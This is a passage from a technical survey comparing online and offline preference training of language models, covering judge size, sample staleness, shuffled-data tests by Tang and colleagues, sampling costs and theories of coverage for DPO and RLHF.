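The gap between online and offline training was large for all three losses, which is early evidence that the data matter more than the loss. But the online and offline runs differed in their labels as well as their responses. The offline labels came from people, and the online labels came from PaLM 2-L, a much larger model than the policy. When Guo and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with smaller models providing the online labels, online DPO lost its advantage over offline DPO. The win rates below are for online DPO, with Gemini Pro as the evaluator.

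| Judge during training | Against the starting model | Against offline DPO |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 82% | 36% |
| PaLM 2-S | 87% | 47% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95% | 82% |

Human raters saw a smaller difference, scoring the policy trained with the XS judge 3.41 out of 5 and offline DPO 3.46. On this task, fresh samples with a weak judge did no better than a well-chosen offline checkpoint with human labels. A weak judge was enough on helpful dialogue, where PaLM 2-XS judged responses from the larger PaLM 2-S and the resulting policy beat offline DPO 59% of the time.

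Another variant kept online sampling but replaced the prompted judge with a fixed reward model trained on PaLM 2-L's labels. The resulting policy won less than 30% of comparisons with the policy trained on PaLM 2-L's direct judgements. The reward model had not been trained on responses from the changing policy, so with fresh sampling the judge had to extrapolate instead of the policy.

Dong and colleagues published a recipe for the iterative method, with code and data. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, trained a reward model on a mixture of open preference datasets, and ran three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. Each round started from the previous round's model but kept the original fine-tuned model as the reference policy. The final model beat the offline DPO baseline on AlpacaEval 2 (31.3% against 22.5%, after correction for length) and on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user questions (29.1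 against 22.4). It scored about the same as the baseline on mathematics, coding and factual tests.

The choice of reward model again made a large difference. When the researchers swapped theirs for UltraRM-13B, which favours long answers more strongly, the AlpacaEval score fell to 20.7%, below that of offline DPO. When they kept their own reward model and subtracted a penalty for length, the average answer shrank by 42% and the AlpacaEval score rose to 38.1%, but the Arena-Hard score fell to 22.1. They could also raise the AlpacaEval score to 44.8%, but scores on the academic tests then dropped significantly. They rejected that model and chose the published one by having people read its answers to a random set of prompts.

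### How old the samples may be

A policy can move very far from the model that generated its first samples. Dong and colleagues cite an early Anthropic training run in which the average ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ exceeded $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion. The samples therefore need to be refreshed during training, but doing this at every update is slow because the processors that train the policy must wait for new answers.

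Noukhovitch and colleagues measured how much delay between sampling and training is tolerable. They trained Pythia models on the Reddit summaries, using a gold reward model with 6.7 billion parameters and, as the judge, a smaller proxy. In each round the policy answered enough prompts for $N$ updates and then trained on its answers, with $N$ between 1 and 64. Each run had 256 updates, so at $N = 64$ only four versions of the policy generated samples.

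They began with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the most common reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. Its final win rate fell as $N$ grew, though there was little difference between $N = 1$ and $N = 2$. But when the researchers plotted win rate against drift, all the runs followed the same curve, and policies trained on older samples had not moved as far along it. Within this range, stale data slowed PPO without worsening the trade-off between quality and drift.

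Online DPO was less sensitive to stale samples than PPO or a simpler reinforcement learning method, and it was the only one to learn a reasonable amount at $N = 64$. It draws two responses per prompt instead of one, which might have explained the difference, so the researchers tested a method that also draws two but only imitates the better one. That method did not keep its performance, so online DPO's advantage probably comes from directly contrasting a good answer with a bad one.

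Stale samples harmed larger policies less. At 2.8 billion parameters, even the run with $N = 64$ ended close to the best result. A larger reward model did not reduce the harm from stale samples, but it let the policy reach the same win rate with less drift. This fits the distinction between extrapolation error and judge error, since a better judge reduced over-optimisation without making old samples more useful.

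Lanchantin and colleagues tested longer delays on a stronger model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They scored answers to mathematics problems with an exact checker, and answers to real user requests from the WildChat dataset with a reward model, Athene-RM-8B. Unlike the pairs in most offline datasets, their offline pairs came from the starting model. The mathematics columns show accuracy in percent, and GPT-4o judged the answers on the other two benchmarks.

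| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Refresh every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | unstable | unstable |
| Refresh every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Refresh every 5 updates | not run | not run | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Refresh every update | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |

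In mathematics, a refresh every 100 updates worked as well as one at every update. On user requests, an interval of 10 was nearly as good as refreshing at every update, except on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the evaluator. With an older GPT-4 model as the evaluator, there was no such gap (59.4 against 60.1). An interval of 100 made training on user requests unstable. That task had only 1,000 prompts, so 100 updates meant about three passes through them on old samples. It also used a $\beta$ of 0.01, against 0.1 for mathematics, which allows the policy to move further between refreshes. A safe interval therefore depends on how fast the policy changes, and may differ between tasks.

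In the mathematics comparison, the online and semi-online runs updated the reference policy along with the sampler, while the offline run kept it fixed. The comparison on user requests better isolates the effect of refreshing the sampler, because the reference policy stayed fixed in every run. The gap between offline and online was wide there too.

Offline DPO can make preferred responses substantially less probable. This did not happen in the online and semi-online mathematics runs, where adding a loss term to keep the probability of preferred responses up, a common fix for offline DPO, did not help.

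However, online sampling covers only the prompts in the training set. Training on WildChat requests alone cut the model's accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%, even though every update used newly sampled answers. Training on both user requests and math problems, each with its own judge, raised Math500 accuracy to 57.3% and kept the gains on user requests.

Later work has made reinforcement learning more tolerant of stale samples. Much of it concerns group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each response with the average of several responses to the same prompt. These methods usually correct for old samples with an importance weight, the ratio of a response's probability under the current policy to its probability under the sampler. These weights can become extreme. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more probable under the current policy, the response's weight is about 21,000.

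Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that when samples are old, a few responses with huge importance weights dominate the update. Lowering the learning rate when this happens kept training stable with samples 128 steps old. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) describes a simple off-policy method that equals or beats GRPO on competition mathematics and code generation with fewer samples. The DPO loss contains no importance weights, which may partly explain why it copes well with older data. However, Nguyen and colleagues' analysis of the offline case implies that its penalty still tracks the true KL divergence less closely as the samples age.

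### What sampling and judging cost

In Guo and colleagues' set-up, each update needed 256 new responses, grouped into 128 pairs. A judge much larger than the policy read each pair twice, so each update also needed 256 judge calls. The model's behaviour changed visibly after about 2,000 updates, or 256,000 judged pairs, nearly three times the number in the Reddit summary dataset. Few projects could pay people to judge that many pairs while a training run is paused, so most online experiments use a model as the judge.

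Choosing the best and worst of several responses shifts more of the compute to generation. Dong and colleagues describe their method as best and worst of eight, but count 16 responses per prompt in their total. At 16, three rounds produce 960,000 responses, of which training uses at most 120,000. A reward model can score 16 responses in 16 evaluations, while a judge that can only compare two responses at a time would need 120 comparisons to cover every pair. Partly for this reason, the researchers used a reward model, although their pairwise model was better at judging reasoning.

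Noukhovitch and colleagues found that a library built for generation produced text from a 7-billion-parameter model 12 times as fast as a standard training library did. Generation and training software run best on separate processors, but in an ordinary online loop one group of processors then sits idle while the other works. *Asynchronous* training runs both at once. While the policy trains on one batch, a copy of it that is one step old generates the next.

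| Task and model | Ordinary online DPO | Asynchronous online DPO | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat, Llama 3.1 8B | 57.2% win rate | 57.2% win rate | 38% |
| School mathematics, Rho 1B | 52.2% correct | 52.6% correct | 41% |

The drift from the starting model was also about the same in both versions. To make further savings when generation was the bottleneck, the researchers trained two or three times on each batch. This raised the win rate for a given number of samples in the smaller models, but it also increased the KL divergence needed to reach a given win rate.

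Longer delays save more time. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that with a refresh every $s$ updates, the policy can answer all the prompts for those updates in parallel. Their runs still used 8 processors for generation and judging, alongside 32 for training. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), when models write long chains of reasoning, one very long answer can hold up an entire batch if training has to wait for it. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) replaces the loss with one designed for stored samples, and reports faster training and better results than online DPO.

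### Which studies measured drift

Over-optimisation concerns how quality changes as a policy drifts from its reference model, so a final score alone can't show where on that curve the policy is. One policy might score higher than another because it gets more quality from the same KL divergence, or because its training happened to stop nearer its peak. The studies differ in what they recorded.

| Study | Updates between refreshes | Judge during training | How they reported quality |
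|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, 3B model | one round | gold model, or learned proxy | against KL divergence |
| Xiong and colleagues, 7B model | one round | reward model | win rate after each round |
| Guo and colleagues | 1 | prompted language model | against training steps |
| Dong and colleagues | about 300 | reward model | final benchmarks |
| Noukhovitch and colleagues | 1 to 64 | learned proxy | against estimated KL divergence |
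| Lanchantin and colleagues | 1 to 100 | exact checker or reward model | final benchmarks |

In Guo and colleagues' experiments, online DPO kept improving well after offline DPO had declined. But they plotted the results against training steps, and the online policy may have drifted from the starting model more slowly per step. Noukhovitch and colleagues estimated KL divergence from how improbable the policy's summaries were under the starting model. This estimate leaves out how varied the summaries are, so a policy that repeats a few ordinary phrases would seem closer to the starting model than it is.

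The most direct evidence comes from Xiong and colleagues' smaller model. With the gold model as judge, each round of iterative DPO gave a higher gold reward than the previous round at the same KL divergence. With the learned proxy as judge, multi-step RSO also had a better curve than the single-step version. Fresh samples therefore improved the trade-off between gold reward and KL divergence, even with an imperfect judge. But each curve ends at the highest gold reward the method reached, so the plots show a later and higher peak but not how steeply quality falls beyond it.

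## A controlled test of coverage, sample order and loss

Most comparisons of online and offline training change several things at once. In the PaLM 2 experiments, for example, the online policy trained on fresh responses and on labels from a different judge. Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave both methods the same loss, starting policy and original preference data, and tracked both past their peak performance. They then tested five explanations for the gap they found between the two methods. One test separates the effect of which responses are in a dataset from the effect of the order in which a policy trains on them.

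### Two routes from the same comparisons

The experiments used four open datasets: Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpful dialogues, Anthropic's harmless dialogues, and answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots side by side. All the models came from Google's T5 family. For each dataset, the researchers trained a gold preference model with 11 billion parameters on the human choices. They then used it to relabel every pair and as the standard of quality for the rest of the experiments.

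In the offline runs, the researchers trained a policy with 770 million parameters directly on the relabelled pairs, using the IPO loss. For the online runs, they first trained a proxy preference model of the same size on those pairs. The policy then generated two responses to each prompt, the proxy selected one, and the researchers updated the policy on the resulting pairs with the IPO loss. At 32 pairs per step, a run of 4,000 steps produced 128,000 new pairs.

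The offline policy therefore had gold labels, while the online policy had only the proxy's approximation of them. Better labels could not explain any advantage of online training.

The tuning also favoured offline training. The online runs used one configuration, which the researchers tuned on the summaries and kept for the other datasets. For the offline runs, they pooled results from combinations of three learning rates, three values of $\beta$ and two training lengths, up to 20,000 steps.

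The main text of the paper gives the IPO margin as $\beta/2$. This must be a misprint, because the text also states that a larger $\beta$ regularises more strongly, whereas a margin of $\beta/2$ would grow with $\beta$ and push the policy further from the reference. The loss in the appendix, $(\beta h - \tfrac{1}{2})^2$, is smallest at the standard margin, $h = 1/(2\beta)$. At the default $\beta$ of 0.1 this margin is 5, so the loss is smallest when training has multiplied the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by $e^5$, or about 150.

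The researchers measured each policy's quality by its win rate against a fixed baseline on 2,048 prompts, with the gold model as judge. The baseline was hard to beat because they had trained it online with the same judge. At this sample size, a win rate has a standard error of about 1 percentage point. The prompts came from the training set, so the results do not show how well the policies handle new prompts.

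### A higher peak with worse labels

On all four datasets, the win rates of both online and offline policies rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. The online policies always reached a higher peak and generally scored better than offline policies at the same KL divergence. The difference was larger for summaries and helpful dialogue than for the other two datasets.

Fresh samples thus improved the trade-off between quality and drift but did not prevent over-optimisation, partly because of errors in the proxy. Tang and colleagues compared the proxy's choices with the gold model's on pairs from successive stages of an online run, and found that the proxy became less accurate as training went on. They attribute this to the policy moving away from the responses on which the proxy had trained. Each estimate used only 64 pairs, so it could easily be off by 5 percentage points, but the downward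 trend is consistent with proxy error contributing to over-optimisation. The later pairs may also have been harder to judge if the policy's two responses had become more similar in quality.

The researchers then considered why offline training did worse. Each of their five explanations implies a change that ought to help it:

| Possible explanation | Change that should help |
|---|---|
| Online data include a wider range of responses | Give the offline policy all the online data |
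| The offline responses are too poor | Use pairs written by a better policy |
| The offline policy ranks pairs less accurately than a preference model | Make the policy a better classifier |
| Losses that contrast two responses cause the trouble | Use a loss that only imitates the preferred response |
| The policy is too small | Use a larger policy |

### The same pairs in a different order

To test whether a wider range of responses was enough, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, along with the proxy's label. They then trained a second policy, starting from the same model, on these pairs in their original order. This should repeat the online run exactly, and the training statistics matched to within about 0.1%. But a mismatch in how the software split text into tokens, or the loss of one or two batches, made the learning curves diverge drastically.

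They then shuffled the saved pairs and trained new policies on them. The shuffled data contained the same prompts, responses and labels as the online run, so the range of responses was identical. With the IPO loss, these policies did little better than ordinary offline training, and they still did significantly worse than online training on most of the datasets.

Shuffled and online training differ only in sample order, so comparing them isolates the effect of order. The shuffled and ordinary offline data differ in both responses and labels, because the shuffled pairs had proxy labels and the offline pairs had gold ones. The less accurate proxy labels could therefore hide a benefit from the wider range of responses in the shuffled data.

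*Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) provides some evidence that order does not always matter in preference training. It describes experiments in which small models trained on several fixed sources of preferences, one after another. Reordering the sources changed the results about as much as repeating the training did. Because the sources were fixed, no order had a special relation to the policy. In an online run, each batch comes from the policy that is about to train on it, and shuffling breaks this link.

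### Two senses of coverage

The result requires a distinction between coverage by the dataset as a whole and coverage of the current policy at each update. Let $\pi_t$ be the policy at update $t$, and let $\mu_t$ be the distribution that produced the batch for that update. Averaging $\mu_t$ over the whole run gives $\bar\mu$, the distribution of the complete dataset. The two kinds of coverage then depend on different ratios:

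$$\text{dataset as a whole: } \max_y \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)}{\bar\mu(y \mid x)}, \qquad \text{current policy: } \max_y \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)}{\mu_t(y \mid x)}.$$

In fully online training, $\mu_t = \pi_t$, so the ratio for the current policy is always 1, the best possible value. Shuffling leaves $\bar\mu$ unchanged but draws every batch from it instead of from the current policy.

For example, suppose 80% of an online policy's summaries contain an invented detail for 200 of its 4,000 training steps. Each batch of 32 pairs has 64 summaries, so about 51 of them have this fault during those steps. If the proxy marks them down, the policy receives a strong correction while it is making the mistake. Shuffling spreads the same 10,000 or so faulty summaries over the whole run, at two or three per batch. If a policy trained on the shuffled data develops the same fault, each batch contains only a twentieth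 as many examples of it as the online policy had.

The second policy may also develop a different fault. The saved data contain the online policy's mistakes, and a policy trained on the same data in another order will change differently as it trains. If it starts to write summaries that the online policy never wrote, the dataset contains no examples of them, and $\pi_t/\bar\mu$ is infinite. The shuffled dataset then fails to cover the new policy in either sense, even though it covers the old one well.

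Both senses of coverage appear in theoretical work. Song and colleagues prove that offline DPO has no performance guarantee if the fixed dataset covers only some of the possible responses. Kim and colleagues analyse how coverage improves as an on-policy learner changes.

### Where order mattered less

Tang and colleagues varied how thoroughly they shuffled the saved data. Light shuffling left the curve of win rate against KL divergence about the same, but heavier shuffling lowered it significantly. In the example above, moving each pair by 20 or 30 steps would leave most of the faulty summaries in the phase where they are useful. The finding agrees with the later experiments in which online DPO tolerated samples several updates old.

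On Chatbot Arena, even full shuffling had little effect, and the policies trained on shuffled data came much closer to the online result. Tang and colleagues accept that the range of responses may explain most of the gap on this dataset, though the difference in peak performance was small to begin with.

The clearest exception came from a change of loss. The best-of-2 loss ignores the rejected response and trains the policy to imitate the preferred one:

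$$L_{\text{Bo2}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,[\log \pi(y_w \mid x)].$$

With this loss, online training still beat ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, where the offline policy did as well or slightly better. The contrast between two responses therefore cannot be the only cause of the offline deficit. But shuffled data gave about the same trade-off as online training over the range of KL divergence that the runs reached, so the order of the responses no longer mattered much once the policy had the right ones.

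A likely reason is that the best-of-2 loss, which trains the policy to imitate preferred responses, also constrains the probability of unseen responses. If 60% of the preferred responses to a prompt are A and 40% are B, the loss is smallest when the policy gives A 60% probability and B 40%. Any probability on an unseen response C raises the loss above this minimum. IPO and DPO lack this penalty, so they depend on fresh samples to correct such a response. When both responses are poor, however, imitation teaches the policy to copy the less poor one.

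This exception seems to conflict with Noukhovitch and colleagues, who found that the best-of-2 loss performed poorly on stale samples while online DPO performed well. But stale samples come only from earlier policies, whereas the shuffled dataset also contained preferred responses from the end of a successful online run, which the policy could imitate directly. Choosing the better of two responses shifts the distribution very little, by a KL divergence of at most 0.19, so a policy that imitates such choices improves slowly unless the sampler is refreshed often.

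Larger policies also narrowed the gap between shuffled and online training. Tang and colleagues trained policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters, still using the 770-million-parameter proxy. At the largest size, the best results from shuffled data were significantly closer to the best online results on two of the three datasets tested. The gap between ordinary offline and online training also narrowed, but more slowly.

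In larger models, the range of responses in the dataset may therefore matter more and their order less. But the researchers also reduced the batch size to 8 for the 11-billion-parameter policy and shortened its training, so it saw at most a quarter as many pairs. Shuffling harms a policy less if it changes less during training. The larger policies still over-optimised, which the researchers take as a sign that the proxy remained the bottleneck. The peaks occurred at similar KL divergences across model sizes, but each size had its own starting model, so these values are not strictly comparable.

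### Pairs from a strong policy

Offline data might fail because the responses are not good enough. Tang and colleagues tested this by having the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, generate both responses in every pair, which the gold model then labelled. A new policy trained on these pairs for up to 20,000 steps improved only slightly on the starting model. The researchers then varied the source of the two responses, still using gold labels.

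| Authors of the two responses | Result of offline training |
|---|---|
| The original dataset | Hard to beat |
| Starting policy and online policy at step 800 | Similar; which was better depended on the dataset |
| Online policy at steps 800 and 4,000 | Worse, despite a clear contrast in quality |
| Online policy at step 4,000, both responses | Win rate stayed low |

The datasets that worked contained responses close to what the starting policy would write. A larger difference in quality between the two responses in a pair did not help when both came from later policies.

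One explanation is that the loss depends only on the difference between two responses, so whatever they have in common tends to cancel. Two excellent summaries may both be short and accurate, in which case comparing them teaches the policy little about either quality. If one summary comes from the starting policy and loses, the pair shows what is wrong with the policy's current responses. Strong responses cover what the policy should eventually produce, but the first updates need data that covers what it produces at the start.

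Before preference training, the researchers fine-tuned the starting policy on both responses from every pair in all four datasets. This gave the original dataset an unusual advantage, because its responses resembled the policy's own samples more closely than responses written by unrelated models would. The gap between offline and online training might well be wider with a dataset from unrelated models.

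Tang and colleagues also argue that the failure of strong pairs contradicts the theory of IPO. If the data cover every possible response, the ideal policy maximises

$$P(\pi \text{ beats } \mu) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\mu$ is the policy that wrote the data. They read this as a prediction that the trained policy should improve on $\mu$, whereas in practice it remained far worse. They suspect that the theory fails because a strong policy gives only a small part of the possible responses.

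The formula also penalises drift from the reference policy, which weakens the prediction. If $\mu$ has a KL divergence of 5 from the reference and $\beta = 0.1$, copying $\mu$ scores $0.5 - 0.1 \times 5 = 0$, and a policy that never moved from the reference would score at least as well. But the penalty cannot explain why the trained policies drifted far and still hardly improved, so missing coverage remains the more plausible explanation.

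### Better at ranking, worse at writing

Tang and colleagues also measured implicit-reward accuracy, using the gold model's choices as the correct answers. The preference models reached 70% to 90% accuracy on their training data, while offline policies of the same size peaked at about 70%. The preference model was also more accurate than the policies on new pairs from an online run, even after its accuracy had declined. This may be because it scores both responses together with a single number, while a policy's preference depends on the probabilities it assigns to whole texts.

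The first half of the explanation holds, because a separate preference model ranked responses better than a policy did. But better ranking did not make a policy write better responses. As in the earlier Pythia experiments, accuracy on the preference dataset correlated little with win rate among the offline runs. The online policies wrote the best responses, although their accuracy on that dataset stayed slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

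Offline and online training improve different things. An offline policy keeps training on the same pairs, so it can learn to rank them by making the preferred response unlikely and the rejected one even less likely. In these experiments, the preferred responses became less likely under every method, but the drop was largest in offline training. An online policy never trains on the dataset's pairs. It trains on its own samples, which change as soon as it begins to favour one kind of response, so its later comparisons are between better responses.

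Even the online policies' implicit rewards did not rank the policies' own samples significantly better than chance. If the gold preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the implicit reward of the theoretically optimal policy would order all responses correctly. All the policies were therefore probably far from that optimum, even though online training improved their responses.

Later studies also found that, as training continues, a model's ranking accuracy can stop being a guide to how well it writes. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) examined checkpoints from one epoch of DPO on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and found that ranking accuracy and win rate were correlated only while the model was still close to the reference. In *Ultra-DPO*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that DPO's accuracy on held-out comparisons from Anthropic's dialogues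 kept rising while its win rate peaked and declined. Memorisation of the training pairs therefore does not explain the problem on its own.

*Preference learning made easy* (2025) shows in simulations that one policy can have a lower DPO loss than another but also a lower win rate, even when the true preference probabilities are known.

### Later tests of the same gap

Tang and colleagues used models that are small and old by current standards, and responses of around 128 tokens or fewer. They did not run DPO itself, although they expected it to behave much like IPO. They also did not try people, prompted language models or exact checkers as the online judge. Their gold labels came from a network of the same family as the proxy, which may have made the preferences easier to learn than those of real people.

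Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ran a similar controlled comparison with DPO. They trained Pythia models on the Reddit summaries, with the same hyperparameters online and offline, and trained the online reward model on the same comparisons as the offline policy. In each online round, the policy generated 25 summaries per prompt and the reward model picked the best and worst. GPT-4o judged the results over three random seeds.

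Online DPO again outperformed offline DPO, and a second epoch of offline DPO did not close the gap. With less preference data, the online advantage stayed at about 10 to 12 points of win rate. A round of online training with no new human labels also improved a policy that had already completed offline DPO.

Another of their experiments helps show when fresh samples are useful. This time the starting policy had written all the offline pairs, and GPT-4o had labelled them. An online round from the starting policy now did no better than offline DPO, since its samples came from the same distribution as the offline data. An online round from the policy produced by offline DPO still helped. Fresh samples therefore helped only after training had changed the policy, which fits the importance of covering the current policy.

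Swamy and colleagues nevertheless dispute Tang and colleagues' conclusion that on-policy samples are valuable in themselves. They point out that the reward model learned only from the existing comparisons, so its labels on new samples add no information about human preferences. They also prove that online and offline training have the same solution if optimisation is exact and the reward model and policy can represent the same set of rewards. They argue that online training does better in practice because judging summaries is easier to learn than writing good ones, so the reward model learns more from the same data.

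They tested this with two tasks in which judging should be no easier than writing. In one, the policy wrote two-word summaries, and online training gained at most about 1 percentage point. In the other, the score was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written reference summary appears in the output in the same order. Judging by this score requires knowledge of the reference summary, and a model with that knowledge could write it out. Online training brought no improvement on this second task.

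These results show that fresh samples are not enough if the judge's labels add no useful information. But a better judge alone cannot explain the result of the shuffled-data test, because the online and shuffled runs used the same pairs and proxy labels. With the IPO loss, the policy benefited fully only when the labels were for responses it was currently likely to give.

He and colleagues report results that favour offline training. They compared offline DPO on human labels with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, which used a reward model trained on the same data. On Anthropic's dialogues, GRPO's win rate kept rising over the range they tested, while DPO's peaked and fell. But DPO did better at the same KL divergence early in training, and it still led at the end, winning 84.4% of comparisons with the starting model to GRPO's 81.6%. On another dataset, HelpSteer3, with an 8-billion-parameter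 Llama 3.1 model, DPO led by 65.8% to 62.6%.

With about 1,000 prompts per test, each of these win rates has a standard error of 1 to 1.5 points, so the differences are only suggestive. The two methods also used different losses, which makes this a weaker test of sampling than Tang and colleagues' comparison. Still, the result shows that training on direct human labels can work better than training on fresh samples with proxy labels, at least before the policy has drifted far during offline training. Noise in human choices may make a good proxy harder to train than in an experiment where a single network supplies consistent labels.

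Lanchantin and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 with online GRPO, so the effect of changing the loss can be compared with the effect of changing the data. Replacing online DPO with online GRPO changed the scores on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and Math500 by −4, +4 and −1 points. Offline and online DPO differed by more on these benchmarks (23, 12 and 5 points), so the source of the responses mattered more than the choice between these two losses.

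Whether fresh samples are best seems to depend on the task and the model. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) reports that on-policy pairs worked better for mathematics and coding, and pairs from other models for creative writing and personal recommendations. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) describes differences between models and suggests that the better source of pairs changes as alignment progresses.

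Experiments with the newer Qwen3 models show that larger policies can still suffer from old samples. *GAC* (2026) compares up-to-date GRPO with versions trained on samples 16 updates old, across seven reasoning benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model, up-to-date GRPO scored 53.8%, while two methods designed for off-policy data scored 4 to 5 points lower. Another method, which adjusts the gradients to keep training stable, reached 53.7% at the same 16-update delay, so a better update rule recovered almost all the lost performance without fresher samples. At a delay of 32 updates, ordinary GRPO collapsed.

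The Llama and Qwen3 experiments show that modern models benefit from recent samples. Neither set of experiments included a run on shuffled online data, so they cannot separate the benefit of seeing a wider range of responses from the benefit of seeing them at the right time.

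## Theories of why fresh samples help

Offline and online DPO would reach the same policy if the data covered every response, the models could represent the true preferences and training found the exact optimum. Real training meets none of these conditions, and theorists disagree about which failure explains the advantage of fresh samples. The answer affects how to limit over-optimisation, because more sampling can supply missing data about the policy's own responses but can't by itself make up for a poor judge of those responses.

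### A penalty that acts only on the data

Song and colleagues compare offline DPO with classical RLHF when both learn from the same preference pairs, generated by the reference policy. RLHF also draws fresh samples from the policy being trained and measures the KL penalty on them. The reward model scores these samples, so people provide no new labels. Song and colleagues leave methods that collect new preference labels during training, such as online DPO, to future work.

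Their theorem uses two versions of coverage. *Global coverage* means that some constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}} \quad \text{for every policy } \pi \text{ and every response } y.$$

Global coverage requires a bound for every policy, including one that always gives the response least likely under the reference policy, so in effect the reference policy must give every response a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$. *Partial coverage* requires such a bound only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference is at most $D$, so the constant $C_D$ can be much smaller.

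Let $\delta$ be the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference policy's responses. With global coverage, offline DPO falls short of the best value of the KL-penalised objective by at most order $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\delta}$. Without global coverage, the shortfall can be infinite even when $\delta$ is tiny. RLHF needs only partial coverage, and its shortfall is of order $C_D\sqrt{\delta}$.

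The proof that DPO can fail uses only three responses. Suppose the reference policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ half the time each and never gives $y_3$, $\beta = 1$, and the optimal policy is (0.6, 0.4, 0). A new policy lowers the log-probabilities of $y_1$ and $y_2$ by 0.1 each and gives the freed probability to $y_3$, which results in (0.543, 0.362, 0.095). Its implicit reward is wrong by only 0.1 on each response in the data, so $\delta = 0.01$. Because the two errors are equal, they cancel in $h$, and the DPO loss is exactly at its minimum. But the KL divergence is infinite because it contains the term $0.095 \log(0.095/0)$.

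Earlier counterexamples relied on unanimous labels or on large errors in the implicit reward. In this one, the policy has learned the preferences in its data almost perfectly. The KL penalty fails because DPO applies it only to responses in the dataset.

RLHF rules this policy out. On its own objective, the trained policy must score at least as well as the reference policy, which pays no penalty. If all learned rewards lie between $-B$ and $B$, the trained policy can gain at most $2B$ in reward, so

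$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2B}{\beta}.$$

This is the limit $D$ in the theorem. The separation between the two methods depends on the bound $B$, because a reward model that could give $y_3$ unlimited reward would make RLHF fail too. Song and colleagues justify the bound by noting that engineers routinely clip or normalise rewards. DPO's implicit reward is the logarithm of a probability ratio, which has no such bound.

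A language model gives every text a non-zero probability, so the failure is less absolute in practice. If the reference policy gave $y_3$ once in a trillion samples, the KL divergence in the example would be about 2.3 instead of infinite. But $C_{\text{glo}}$ would be at least a trillion, which makes the guarantee for DPO useless. The guarantee for RLHF can be weak too. With $B = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the KL limit is 20, which would allow a policy to always give a response that the reference policy gives once in 485 million samples. The theorem shows that RLHF has a stronger guarantee than DPO, but not how large the gap between them would be in a real training run.

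It also does not apply directly to online DPO, which has no separate KL term. Fresh pairs may still restore some of the missing penalty. Nguyen and colleagues showed that when the pairs come from the current policy, part of the DPO loss acts like a KL penalty, at least while the gaps are small. However, Song and colleagues tested a hybrid method called HyPO, which adds a KL penalty on fresh samples to offline DPO, and found that it did better than offline DPO but did not match RLHF. They suspect that a separate reward model may also generalise better.

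### Coverage through shared features

No dataset can contain every possible response, so global coverage in this strict sense is impossible. Offline DPO can still work because responses share features. If labellers prefer a fairly clear answer to an unclear one, a model that represents clarity can rank a very clear answer higher still, even if that answer never appears in the data.

Song and colleagues tested this with 100 artificial responses, each described by 16 numbers that determined its true reward. They generated 10,000 preference pairs from only the first 50 responses, which did not include the best one. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning made the preferred responses in the data less likely and the unseen best response more likely. The drop in the preferred responses' likelihood was a side effect of correct extrapolation here, though such a drop is often taken as a warning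 sign.

They then removed the shared features, so learning about one response revealed nothing about any other. With 500 responses and data on half of them, DPO raised the average probability of the unseen half, although it had no information about the quality of those responses. Whether DPO extrapolated well therefore depended on what the responses had in common. This suggests measuring coverage by features rather than individual responses.

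### How coverage improves from round to round

Kim and colleagues do this in their analysis of on-policy DPO. Most theories treat coverage as a fixed property of the dataset, but they study how it changes as the sampler improves. Their policies have the form

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(\theta \cdot \phi(x,y)\big),$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ is a fixed list of numbers that describe the response and $\theta$ is a list of weights to learn. The reference policy has $\theta = 0$. The target policy, which is the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, has weights $\theta^*$ at a distance of at most $R$ from zero.

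A pair of responses provides evidence about a feature's weight only if the responses differ in that feature. Suppose the target policy includes a joke in half of its answers, while the sampler does so once in 1,000. Most pairs from the sampler then contain no jokes, so they provide no evidence about whether people like them. The presence of a joke has a variance of 0.25 under the target policy and about 0.001 under the sampler, a ratio of 250. Kim and colleagues define coverage as the largest such ratio over all features and combinations of features.

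Let $C(r)$ be the worst value of this ratio for any sampler within distance $r$ of the target. It equals 1 at $r = 0$ and can never exceed $e^{2r}$. In the hardest cases they construct, it grows roughly as $e^r$. Write $C$ for $C(R)$, the value that applies when sampling starts, and $\varepsilon$ for the acceptable distance between the learned weights and $\theta^*$. The numbers of labelled pairs then scale as follows:

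$$\text{offline: at least } \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{on-policy: } \max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C \ln \frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

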